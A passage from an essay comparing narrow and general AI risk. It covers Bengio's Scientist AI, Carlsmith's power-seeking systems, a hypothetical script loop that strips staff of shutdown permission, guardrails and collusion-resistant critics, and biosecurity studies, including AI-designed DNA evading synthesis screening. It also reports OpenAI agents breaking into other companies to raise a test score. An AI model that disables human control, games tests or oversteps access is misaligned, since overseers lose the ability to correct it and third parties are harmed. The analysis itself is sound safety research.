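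Scientist AI would also treat human statements differently than a language model does. When someone writes that a bridge is safe, the system would take it as a fact that the person wrote this, and would treat the bridge's safety as a hidden cause to be inferred, since the writer may be lying or mistaken. Telling a language model to make only true statements doesn't solve this, because its training text includes many false statements by people who were told to tell the truth.

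In the short term, the team would fine-tune an existing leading model to generate explanatory hypotheses, and use it to estimate how badly a request might turn out. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch, partly on artificial examples from its own world model, so that it never learns to imitate people or seek rewards. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the world model, so the system has no freedom to choose answers for their effects. The team also wants it to carry no memory from one query to the next. Some forecasts, such as election predictions, could influence events. To address the worry that a forecaster might control what it predicts, users could ask what would happen in an imagined world where the AI had no effect on anything.

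Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make such a system safer, because its probabilities would be closer to the correct ones, but to make agents more dangerous. Their guarantee, however, holds only as computing power grows without limit. Exact calculation over all theories is impossible for any interesting question, so a real system would approximate it with a neural network, and nobody can be sure in advance that the errors would be harmless. Bengio and colleagues accept this and treat controlling the errors as a large part of the research.

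They also consider reducing intelligence by building narrow agents. A developer can train an agent on limited data for one task, or distil it from a general model by training the smaller system to copy selected behaviour of the larger one. They give self-driving cars as an example, and they don't think narrowness removes the risk entirely. Combining the two approaches has some appeal, because a general system without goals could produce the training data for a narrow expert that does act, and the expert would never learn what it would need to know to escape. This would keep breadth and agency in separate systems, at least until somebody connected several of the experts.

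### Carlsmith's dangerous class

If agency is the problem, it would help to know how much of it is too much, since a robot vacuum cleaner also acts by itself. The most careful attempt comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who picks out systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as hacking, persuasion, engineering or military strategy.
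- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or lost power over people, for instance if it had more computers or if someone tried to turn it off.

Carlsmith says a system doesn't have to be AGI to qualify. It only needs to excel at some powerful set of tasks, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. AlphaGo and self-driving cars both plan, but they fall outside the class. AlphaGo's model of the world covers only the Go board, and Carlsmith doubts that self-driving cars' models include what they could gain from power over humans.

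A risk is existential only if people couldn't recover from the harm. Carlsmith singles out systems that plan to gain and keep power because they would work against attempts to correct the damage they cause. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't act to prevent the cleanup. A system that doesn't seek power can still do great damage with the power it already has, but people can then notice the problem and correct it. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking systems by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

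The definition complicates the simplest version of the agency view. Carlsmith counts a system that only answers questions as an agent if it chooses its answers in order to promote an objective. A language model that writes a business plan because someone asked for one is not an agent in his sense, unless it chose that plan in order to promote an objective. Both kinds of system could produce the same text, so an outsider may be unable to tell them apart. Limiting a system to answering questions therefore doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

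Strategic awareness also requires some breadth. Carlsmith's dangerous system may have only one superhuman skill, such as hacking, but it needs wide knowledge of computers and people before it can use that skill to gain power.

### Power that people hand over

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, though they accept that it could transform society over several decades. They think the risk depends mainly on how much power people give a system when they deploy it, and people can give a great deal of power to a very simple system.

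One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-software company Epic. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests partly measured how well it detected that a doctor had spotted the illness. The program was narrow and had no goals, but its mistakes mattered because hospitals relied on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think such experiences make institutions cautious. They looked at about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. They also expect people to add safeguards, as regulators did when they set new limits on automated trading after the 2010 stock-market "flash crash".

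One advantage over Bengio's plan is that this approach doesn't require a new kind of AI. An organisation can give a system read-only access, require a signature for large payments or keep an off switch within reach. The approach's weakness is that it assumes people decide how much power a system has, as they did with the sepsis tool but not in the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's agents escaped. The evidence of slow adoption also comes from places like hospitals and courts, where mistakes are visible and somebody is liable. Software companies have been much quicker to let agents write and run code.

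### An oracle in a loop

All these proposals face the objection that a collection of harmless parts can behave like an agent, even if none of the parts is one.

Suppose an engineer has a Scientist AI with no memory and no goals, and wants to keep her company's online service running. She writes a short script that runs on the same servers as the service. The script collects the latest logs and lists the commands an administrator could give. For each command, it asks the AI how likely the service is to stay up all month if the script runs that command. It then runs the command with the highest probability, adds the result to the logs and starts again.

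In the first few rounds the script deletes old files and rents a spare server. After that, the logs show that most of the remaining interruptions happen when staff take the service down for maintenance. The AI's answers might now look like this, again with invented figures:

| Command | Chance that the service stays up all month |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 95% |
| Rent a second spare server | 96% |
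| Remove the staff's permission to stop the servers | 99% |

The script removes the permission, and the staff can no longer stop the script either. The AI answered every question correctly but had no goal of its own, and the script is a few dozen lines of code with no understanding. Yet the loop has a goal, set by the wording of the question. It also has a memory in the logs, a way to act through the script, and the AI's knowledge to plan with. In Karnofsky's terms, the engineer has added the instruction to execute A. Bengio and colleagues describe the same possibility and note that a user could create such an agent without meaning to.

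They respond by proposing a second copy of the system as a guardrail. Before the script runs a command, the guardrail estimates the probability that it will cause serious harm, and blocks it if that probability is above some threshold. This would probably work in this example, because the knowledge that put the dangerous command at the top of the list is also enough to predict that staff will lose control of the servers. But someone has to decide that losing control counts as harm, and the engineer has to install the guardrail and leave it switched on. The paper adds that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. It doesn't claim that technical measures will be enough, and it also calls for laws and international treaties.

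Drexler replies that a set of services doesn't automatically merge into one agent. People can consult one service about another's proposal, which they couldn't do with a single mind. The services would have to collude to deceive people jointly, and he lists conditions that make collusion hard. There should be many systems with different training and opposed tasks, and they should have no memory of earlier rounds and little information about the wider situation. Each proposal should go to several critics, any one of which can expose a deception. The engineer could add a critic whose only job is to look for commands that reduce human control.

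This is a good answer to the fear that services will collude. It helps less against the engineer's loop, where a person connected the parts on purpose. Drexler concedes that people could use services to build a complete agent, that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also imagines someone giving a learning system internet access and telling it to maximise the money in certain accounts. He points out that it could profit by betting against a company and then crashing a power grid. The protection he sees in variety is also weaker if most services run on copies of a few general models, since he expects similar systems to collude most easily.

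A simpler precaution is to end the loop after, say, five commands and have the script send the engineer a list of what it proposes next. She would see the third line of the table and reject it. This restores Karnofsky's tool, but it takes up her time and works only while she reads the list. Aguirre's chief executive starts with the same arrangement and ends up clicking "yes, go ahead".

Breadth still affects what a loop can do. If the engineer had connected her script to AlphaFold, it would have received protein structures and no advice about staff permissions. Scientist AI could rank the dangerous command first because its knowledge covered servers, maintenance and the people who carry it out. Such knowledge does nothing by itself, as the agency view holds, but once a few dozen lines of code can supply the missing agency, it largely determines how much harm the loop can do. Using narrow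 models would limit that knowledge, though Carlsmith leaves open how much planning and awareness specialised systems might show in combination.

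## The case that narrow systems can also cause a catastrophe

A person can replace the script in the engineer's loop, and may have a much worse purpose than keeping a service online. The AI could then help cause a catastrophe without any ability outside its own field, as long as that field is dangerous.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon doesn't need AGI, only a model with strong biological abilities. It compares such a model to a toddler with a gun, who is deadly without being clever. Because AI has progressed unevenly so far, the article expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. It accepts that loss of control depends on AGI, so its argument is compatible with Aguirre's.

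Transformer contrasts AGI with everything short of AGI, so some of its examples don't concern narrow systems. GPT-4o, whose flattery may have played a part in several suicides, is a general-purpose model. A chatbot that helped an amateur build a dirty bomb would be one too. Systems that do only one kind of work are the better test, and most of the evidence on them comes from biology and chemistry.

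### More people, or worse weapons

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological design tools, which can help design proteins or other biological agents. He argued that language models mainly increase the number of people who could do harm, because they can explain a subject, help with planning and suggest why an experiment failed. He argued that design tools mainly increase the worst harm a skilled group could do.

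The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why the difference between an AI tutor and a biological design tool matters. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, yet the cult failed to make working biological weapons, partly because he misunderstood some basic points and couldn't get known laboratory methods to work. Sandbrink thinks a good AI tutor might have helped him. A design tool probably wouldn't have, since the cult was already failing with natural agents.

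Sandbrink also fears that AI design tools could help someone make a pathogen that both spreads easily and causes severe disease. Some biologists hypothesise that natural pathogens face a trade-off between the two. If the tools made biological weapons more predictable, the weapons might also appeal more to governments. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but never put them in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops.

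Sandbrink sets out the combinations roughly as follows:

| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can cause the harm that is already possible |
| **With design tools** | Few people can cause it, but the worst case is worse | More people can cause the worse harm |

On this account, a world with only narrow tools would keep one important protection, because few people could use them. General models weaken that protection, which gives some support to people who worry mainly about breadth, even in the field where the case against narrow systems is strongest.

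In 2023 Sandbrink called these risks "still largely speculative". Several groups have since tested parts of his account.

### From a list of molecules to a working virus

In an early demonstration in 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules and set it to search for them. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, including known toxic agents and new ones, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares's 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

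This is probably the clearest evidence that a narrow system can be dangerous. The model could only propose molecules, and changing its objective was enough to make it harmful, without any new abilities. But it produced only a list of candidates, and someone would still have had to work out which were as toxic as predicted and then make one. Chemicals also don't spread from person to person, which is why Sandbrink expects biological agents to be the greater danger.

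The most advanced published work on whole organisms involves bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used Evo 1 and Evo 2, two models that learn from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. The team trained them further on about 15,000 genomes from one family of small phages and used a well-known member of that family, ΦX174, as a template. The models generated thousands of genomes. The team filtered these by computer, had nearly 300 synthesised, and tested them on a harmless strain of *E. coli*.

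Sixteen of the genomes produced working phages, which infected the intended strain. A mixture of them quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a mixture of similar natural phages couldn't. That could eventually help doctors treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics.

The experiment was the first to show that a model can write a complete, working genome. This is still a long way from designing a human pathogen. ΦX174 has just 11 genes, and biologists have studied it thoroughly. Its genome was the first DNA genome anyone sequenced. Even with such a familiar template, about 19 in 20 designs failed. Chan and colleagues also cite later work in which the viable phages Evo 2 produced stayed close to known sequences.

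Chan and colleagues distinguish several achievements that people often treat as one. A model may predict a protein's structure, improve an existing sequence, design a working protein, or write a gene or a whole genome. Building a viable organism from that genome is a further achievement, and building a hazardous one is another. King's team got as far as making a viable virus that infects bacteria. By September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Secret programmes wouldn't publish their results, so the lack of published studies is weaker evidence about governments than about universities.

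### Weak points in the defences

A design has to become physical DNA before it can hurt anyone, and many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. These companies screen orders by comparing them with a list of known hazardous sequences. Sandbrink predicted that design tools would weaken this check, because a redesigned protein may no longer resemble anything on the list.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test whether screening software catches AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, they generated more than 75,000 variants, and the companies' software caught them inconsistently and let thousands through. The researchers then helped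 develop a patch that greatly improved detection but still missed a small fraction.

The test measured whether software recognised the variants, not whether they would have worked. Sandbrink had noted that a redesigned sequence may lose its original function, and that this is hard to predict. Even so, narrow tools had created a way past a safeguard that companies were relying on. People found this weakness before anyone was known to have used it, and mostly fixed it, which gives some support to the view that society can manage these tools.

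The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified about 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Several of the Red tools help predict which mutations might let a pandemic virus escape immunity. Vaccine developers need the same predictions, and used similar models during the COVID-19 pandemic.

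These ratings reflect how much a tool might contribute to misuse and how easily people can get it, so a Red rating is a reason to look closer and doesn't show that anyone could build a weapon with the tool. More troublingly, Chan and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 tools classed as potentially dangerous (61.5%) were fully open source. They also found no correlation between how open a tool was and how much it could contribute to misuse, so developers were apparently not holding back the riskier ones.

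Few developers of specialised biological models add safeguards either. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Only 1.4% of the specialised biological models had any documented safeguard, compared with 95% of the leading general language models. This gap overstates the problem somewhat, because many of the specialised models do things that need no safeguard. Even so, developers of general models take far more precautions, though their models may also have more dangerous abilities. A simple division into safe narrow systems and dangerous general ones would suggest the reverse.

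Part of the reason is technical. A chatbot can learn to refuse a request because the user's words may reveal what they want. A protein model receives a sequence or a structure and returns another one, and neither shows whether the user is designing a medicine. Chan and colleagues conclude that most of the protection has to come from outside the model, for instance from controls on who can use it.

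Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on a small set of human viruses, though its performance was only modest. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, nobody can recall them or stop a user from training the model further.

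### What happened when novices had chatbots

Sandbrink's claim that language models let more people do harm is easier to test with volunteers. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

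Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The people with language models had a lower opinion of the models at the end of the study than in the second week.

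The trial does not rule out a moderate benefit, though. Fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for (about 19% and 40%), so they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the results, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models tested are now more than a year old. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into one project, none of which the trial required.

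Results on computer-based tasks look very different. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks related to biosecurity. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. Chatbots evidently contain a great deal of knowledge that novices can't yet apply in the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly concludes that existing tests make it plausible that language models let amateurs make biological weapons, but don't give strong evidence that they do.

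Automation may narrow that gap, because a tool that is hard to use is safer only while people have to operate it themselves. In one of the experiments that Chan and colleagues review, a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions that a language model had written. General models have also started to do work that used to require a specialised tool. Anthropic's Claude, for example, has designed new proteins that bound to their targets in tests. Zakaria (2026) argues in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the risk from a biological tool changes fundamentally when somebody connects it to a general-purpose AI that can plan.

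Hong's trial is therefore evidence about how many people could do harm. It can't establish how much a design tool would help a trained virologist, and Sandbrink expects the worst case to come from experts using such tools.

### AlphaFold and its broader relatives

AlphaFold is near the bottom of Chan and colleagues' series because it predicts the structure of a protein the user already has in mind. They rate protein design and structure tools together as a moderate risk, which rises when the user can also get DNA made. A structure predictor can help a designer weed out proteins that are unlikely to fold properly. King's team used another structure predictor, ESMFold, to check the proteins encoded in their generated sequences. A malicious designer could presumably use AlphaFold the same way to avoid some failed experiments.

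Other developers can also build on AlphaFold. Epoch AI counts seven biological models fine-tuned from AlphaFold 2, compared with 58 built on ESM-2, a family of protein language models. None of these works traces an attempted weapon to AlphaFold or measures how much it has added to the danger. At most, they support the claim that it has contributed to the danger slightly and indirectly.

AlphaFold is thus a rather favourable example for the claim that narrow AI is safe. The claim would sound much less convincing if the standard example were Urbina's drug-discovery model, which is just as narrow.

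The tools that cause most concern are also less narrow than people sometimes imply. Smith, Rose and colleagues define biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. Yet Evo 2 was trained on DNA from all domains of life, and Epoch AI classifies it as general-purpose in its database. King's team started with models of this breadth and then specialised them to get a working phage. Within biology, then, broader models do seem to have more potential for harm, as the ladder picture of generality would predict. But a model can become quite general within biology without learning anything about people or computers.

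### Nuclear weapons and other indirect routes

A narrow system could also contribute to a catastrophe by informing a decision about existing weapons. For example, a program that examines radar and satellite data for signs of a missile launch could report an attack that wasn't happening, and leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. This could happen even if no one intended a catastrophe and the program had no goals. As with Epic's sepsis tool, the danger would come from how much people relied on the program. A false alarm would do far less harm if officers had enough time and independent evidence to check it, so the design of the command system matters at least as much as the program's accuracy.

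*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) focuses more on how AI changes relations between states. An AI arms race could raise tensions between nuclear powers and push them to build autonomous weapons. AI could also make it easier for one state to break into another's computers or protect its own secrets, and either might make a first strike look more attractive. A large nuclear war could then cause a "nuclear winter", with widespread famine and possibly human extinction.

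Their paper borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. Social media recommendation systems are one example. By promoting whatever keeps people's attention, they can spread false beliefs and deepen political divisions. In a severe pandemic, fewer people might then accept a vaccine or trust the government's advice, so a system that only ranks posts could make the pandemic worse.

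This is a useful correction to the habit of looking for a single system that destroys everything. But almost anything that harms trust or cooperation counts as a risk factor, so we can't tell from the label how much a given system matters. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesize about causes but don't estimate their size. They also leave out most of the ways AI might reduce the same risks, such as by detecting an outbreak early, and say they aren't assessing the net effect.

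One of their routes leads to an existential catastrophe without human extinction. Governments of every kind have adopted facial recognition, voice recognition and predictive policing, which are fairly narrow systems. A repressive state that used them to prevent all opposition, and never fell, would count as an existential catastrophe. There is good evidence that these systems have spread, but the idea that they could make a regime permanent across the whole world remains a conjecture.

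### From mass death to extinction

Even an attack that killed millions might not be an existential catastrophe, yet writers on biological risk often move from one to the other with little argument. Sandbrink, for example, raises the possibility that AI could help overcome the trade-off between how easily a pathogen spreads and how severe it is, and then moves to pathogens "capable of posing an existential threat". He gives a reason to think such a pathogen might be worse than any in nature, but does not explain why it would leave too few survivors for civilisation to recover.

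To get that far, a designer would first have to combine properties such as easy spread, severe disease and escape from immunity in one organism. Chan and colleagues stress that a new sequence isn't automatically a dangerous one. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, found that AI models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. Better models could remove this obstacle, but the disease would then have to reach remote communities and people who had isolated themselves, and keep killing despite quarantines, new vaccines and treatments. The experiments with molecules, phages and screening software don't test any of this, so the case lacks support for the step from a very deadly pandemic to extinction or permanent collapse.

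Mirror life is the strongest challenge to this conclusion. Natural proteins and DNA each come in one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Scientists fear that such an organism could evade immune systems and spread through ecosystems as well as among people, which would make it much harder to contain than an ordinary epidemic. In December 2024, a group of scientists called for a moratorium on research towards creating one. No mirror organism exists, but scientists think mirror bacteria may be possible within decades. AI might speed up the work, though current models do poorly on mirror-image molecules because they have little data to learn from. If the threat is real, it comes mainly from the biology, and AI would make it arrive sooner.

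A smaller catastrophe could also start a larger one. For instance, an engineered pandemic might lead to war between nuclear states if one blamed the other. Mass-casualty risks can therefore contribute to existential risk, although each further step adds uncertainty.

### Whether people can govern the culprit

People who consider narrow AI comparatively safe can accept nearly all of this evidence. They can reply that someone still has to decide to use a drug-discovery model to design a poison, obtain the materials and make it, and that the authorities can intervene at each stage. Governments already restrict dangerous chemicals and pathogens without banning chemistry or biology. Securing laboratories and materials, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise, would work whether or not an attacker had used AI.

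Sandbrink wants governments to require DNA companies to screen their orders, which many already do voluntarily. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes "managed access", in which developers match access to a tool's risk and check that its users are legitimate. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) identifies seven strategies for reducing the risk that AI helps create biological threats. Such measures would not restrict most medical research.

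The reply is strongest when it compares what happens after something goes wrong. A virus may evolve, but it doesn't study the people trying to stop it, copy itself to another country when it learns of a quarantine, or persuade a minister to cancel a vaccine programme. A superhuman system that had escaped control might do all of these. People would therefore have a better chance of recovering from a pandemic, or from Carlsmith's radioactive contamination, than from such a system.

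The argument is less convincing about prevention. The culprit may be a government, which can ignore its own rules, or a dangerous organism could escape from a laboratory where everyone meant well. Arresting the person responsible doesn't stop an infection that is already spreading. Rules designed for chatbots may do little about biological tools, as GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns, partly because the amount of computing that went into a tool may be a poor guide to its danger.

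Managed access also works only if it begins before a developer releases the weights, and most of the tools in the Red group were already fully open. For those tools, governments have to rely on controlling DNA, materials and laboratories. These controls work best while few people have the skills to get around them, and general-purpose models could weaken them as the models become better laboratory assistants.

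## The case for building general systems despite the risk

Some of the people who take these dangers most seriously run the companies that build general-purpose AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They and their defenders give other reasons besides profit for building general systems anyway. They expect general AI to do far more good than narrow tools, they think a broad model can understand what people want from it, and they believe someone else would build it if they stopped.

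### The whole of a biologist's job

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the benefits he expects from AI. He discusses an objection from many biologists that AI can analyse data but can't produce more or turn bad data into good. Biology is short of good data. Experiments on cells can take weeks, animal studies can take months and trials in people often take years, and the results may be too noisy to show what caused what.

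Amodei thinks this objection pictures AI as a tool for analysing data. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that would do everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments, running them by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do, and inventing new ways of measuring things. He treats AlphaFold's success as a proof of principle from a narrow tool in a narrow domain. DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold and is led by Demis Hassabis, also set out to build AGI. Aguirre quotes its mission as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else".

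Amodei thinks biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new technique, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. One example is CRISPR gene editing. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could edit genes in general. He notes that the same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. If AI supplied many more talented researchers, he argues, these discoveries could come at least ten times as fast, giving people 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments still take time.

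He calls the factor of ten a guess. CRISPR also looks more obvious now than it did when it was one of many odd facts about bacteria. But the example shows that biologists can have the facts they need and still not see how to use them, and a program that only predicts protein structures wouldn't have shown them how.

In the discussion under his post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, says he expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many kinds of jobs. He writes that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners also depended on other industries, such as the large-scale production of liquid helium. Similarly, he doubts that better medical AI alone would cure cancer, since people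 also have to develop, manufacture and deliver the treatments. He adds that the abilities that make general agents useful also make them dangerous, so developers can't remove the danger without losing some of the benefit.

Anthropic also argues, more modestly, that agents may matter most in the routine work between discoveries. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), both institutes use agents based on Claude to analyse and annotate data and coordinate projects. The people interviewed were announcing a partnership, so this is better evidence of how laboratories use agents than of how much time the agents save.

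Barnett's point about scanners also limits what general agents could achieve quickly. Charlie Guthmann, a commenter under Barnett's post, replies that a shortage of ideas is not the main reason new drugs are slow to arrive. He says GLP-1 drugs, now sold for diabetes and obesity, were in development for half a century, and that approval alone takes at least seven years. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. A drug that works very well gets through faster, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 did in nine months. But those vaccines were approved during an emergency, and a drug against ageing might take many years to show its effect, whether a person or an AI invented it.

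Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei, focuses on how slow experiments are and how complex cells are. It proposes solving these problems first, then using the resulting data to build a "virtual cell" on which scientists could run experiments by computer. This would be a biological AI tool that human biologists could use without handing over their jobs.

That is close to what Aguirre means when he says people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at tools. Amodei could reply that human biologists took 25 years to see what CRISPR was good for, but a system that only read the literature and suggested connections might have seen it sooner. Aguirre's plan would allow such a system because it would be broad but take no action. The CRISPR example therefore supports breadth more than autonomy. The case for autonomy depends more on the amount of work, because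 requiring people to approve every experiment would slow a very large research programme.

Aguirre also thinks tools would be better for workers. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which wages rise with productivity while AI takes over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once it takes over too much. If that is right, a slower kind of progress might leave many people better off, at least while most of them live on wages.

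### What waiting would cost

Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented. He would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point.

Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A delay that led to a billion deaths would break even if it lowered the risk by 12.5 points. A billion is probably too high, though. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 600 million in a decade, and AI wouldn't save all of them from the first day. With 600 million deaths, the break-even point falls to 7.5 points, and if narrow AI tools prevented half of those deaths during the wait, it would fall below 4. Someone who thinks a decade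 of safety research could cut the risk from 20% to 5% should favour waiting. Barnett believes the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it, so he should not, even if they agree completely about the value of medicine.

These sums count only people alive today. Barnett leaves out later generations partly because nobody can reliably predict effects over billions of years. He also argues that AI systems that wiped out humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so intelligent life would continue. This might reassure someone who cares about intelligence in general, but the outcome would still be an existential catastrophe for humanity.

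Waiting could also leave people exposed to other threats. A critic of AI bans writing in Persuasion, an online magazine, points out that AI systems that could help design a deadly virus could also help design a universal vaccine, and that AI might help against asteroids or climate change. This is a good argument against stopping all AI, but a weaker one against a plan like Aguirre's, because designing vaccines and tracking asteroids are the kind of well-defined scientific jobs he expects tools to do well.

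Barnett also doubts that a pause would teach developers much about safety. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the standard reply in *AGI Ruin*, a revised version of his 2022 essay from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). Engineers can learn from a plane crash because the rest of the world survives it, but nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligent system that killed everyone the first time it could. Developers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, though Yudkowsky expects some problems, such as a system deliberately hiding its aims, to appear only in systems that are already close to dangerous. Learning from mistakes works well for tools, and its value for AGI depends on how many of the serious failures would give a warning that people could survive.

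### A model that understands the request

Breadth makes an AI system less likely to follow an order too literally, and in this respect safer. An old fear is that a machine told to prevent human suffering would do so by killing everybody. A modern language model is unlikely to misread the request that way, because its training text contains so much about what people mean by suffering. Aguirre agrees that current models have enough common sense to avoid foolish moral mistakes.

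A broad model can also detect a harmful purpose. It learns from its training text how people describe their plans and which facts tend to go with which plans. Its developer then uses people's ratings or written principles to train it to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. For example, a user who asks which sedatives have no taste could be a parent whose child spits out medicine. But if the user wrote earlier that he needs his aunt drowsy when she signs her new will, the model can connect the two messages and refuse.

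A protein model has no such messages to connect, so it can't tell a vaccine designer from an attacker. Developers of language models can also write their rules in ordinary language. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) Amodei points out that anyone can read and criticise it. Developers can't give AlphaFold written rules about whom to help, because it takes in only protein sequences.

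An attacker can lie or split a dangerous project into questions that each look innocent. Aguirre says people can get around today's safeguards with modest effort. A laboratory could also use separate models to judge requests and carry them out. For example, it could have a general model question users before passing their requests to a protein tool. Only the general model would need a broad understanding of people, so developers would not have to make every powerful tool general.

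A more serious difficulty is that a system may understand what people want without sharing their goals. Yudkowsky's essay begins from orthogonality, the idea that intelligence can in principle serve almost any goal, and then explains why training might produce such a system. Training corrects a model's false beliefs about the world because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing corrects a wrong goal as long as the model's behaviour looks good in the situations its trainers check.

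Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and for a long time wanting sex and caring for children was enough to produce them. People now understand what evolution selected them for, but that hasn't made them adopt its "goal", and they use contraception. Yudkowsky adds that better understanding could even make the problem worse, because people who rate a model's answers make predictable errors, and a model that understood its raters very well could learn to give answers they would wrongly approve of.

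Evolution is a single example, and AI developers have abilities that natural selection lacked. They can, however imperfectly, state their aim in words, check whether a model has adopted it, and change their method if it hasn't. Barnett argues that models have become steadily better at doing what users want and staying within their guidelines, and he sees no evidence that this is an act. He is right that the mere possibility of deception proves little. But both sides would expect good behaviour from a model that people can still correct, so such behaviour can't settle the matter.

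In July 2026, six months after Barnett wrote this, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A model capable of such an attack could almost certainly have explained, if asked, that the people running the test didn't want it to attack other companies. The incident shows that knowing what people want isn't enough to make a system do it, though it doesn't show that the agents had been pretending to be good.

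A system's understanding of people is a better safeguard against misuse than against loss of control, because the system would also need that understanding to deceive them. Aguirre described the models of early 2025 as in "something of a sweet spot", able to understand what people want but unable to plan elaborate deceptions, but developers plan to build more capable models.

### If one developer stops

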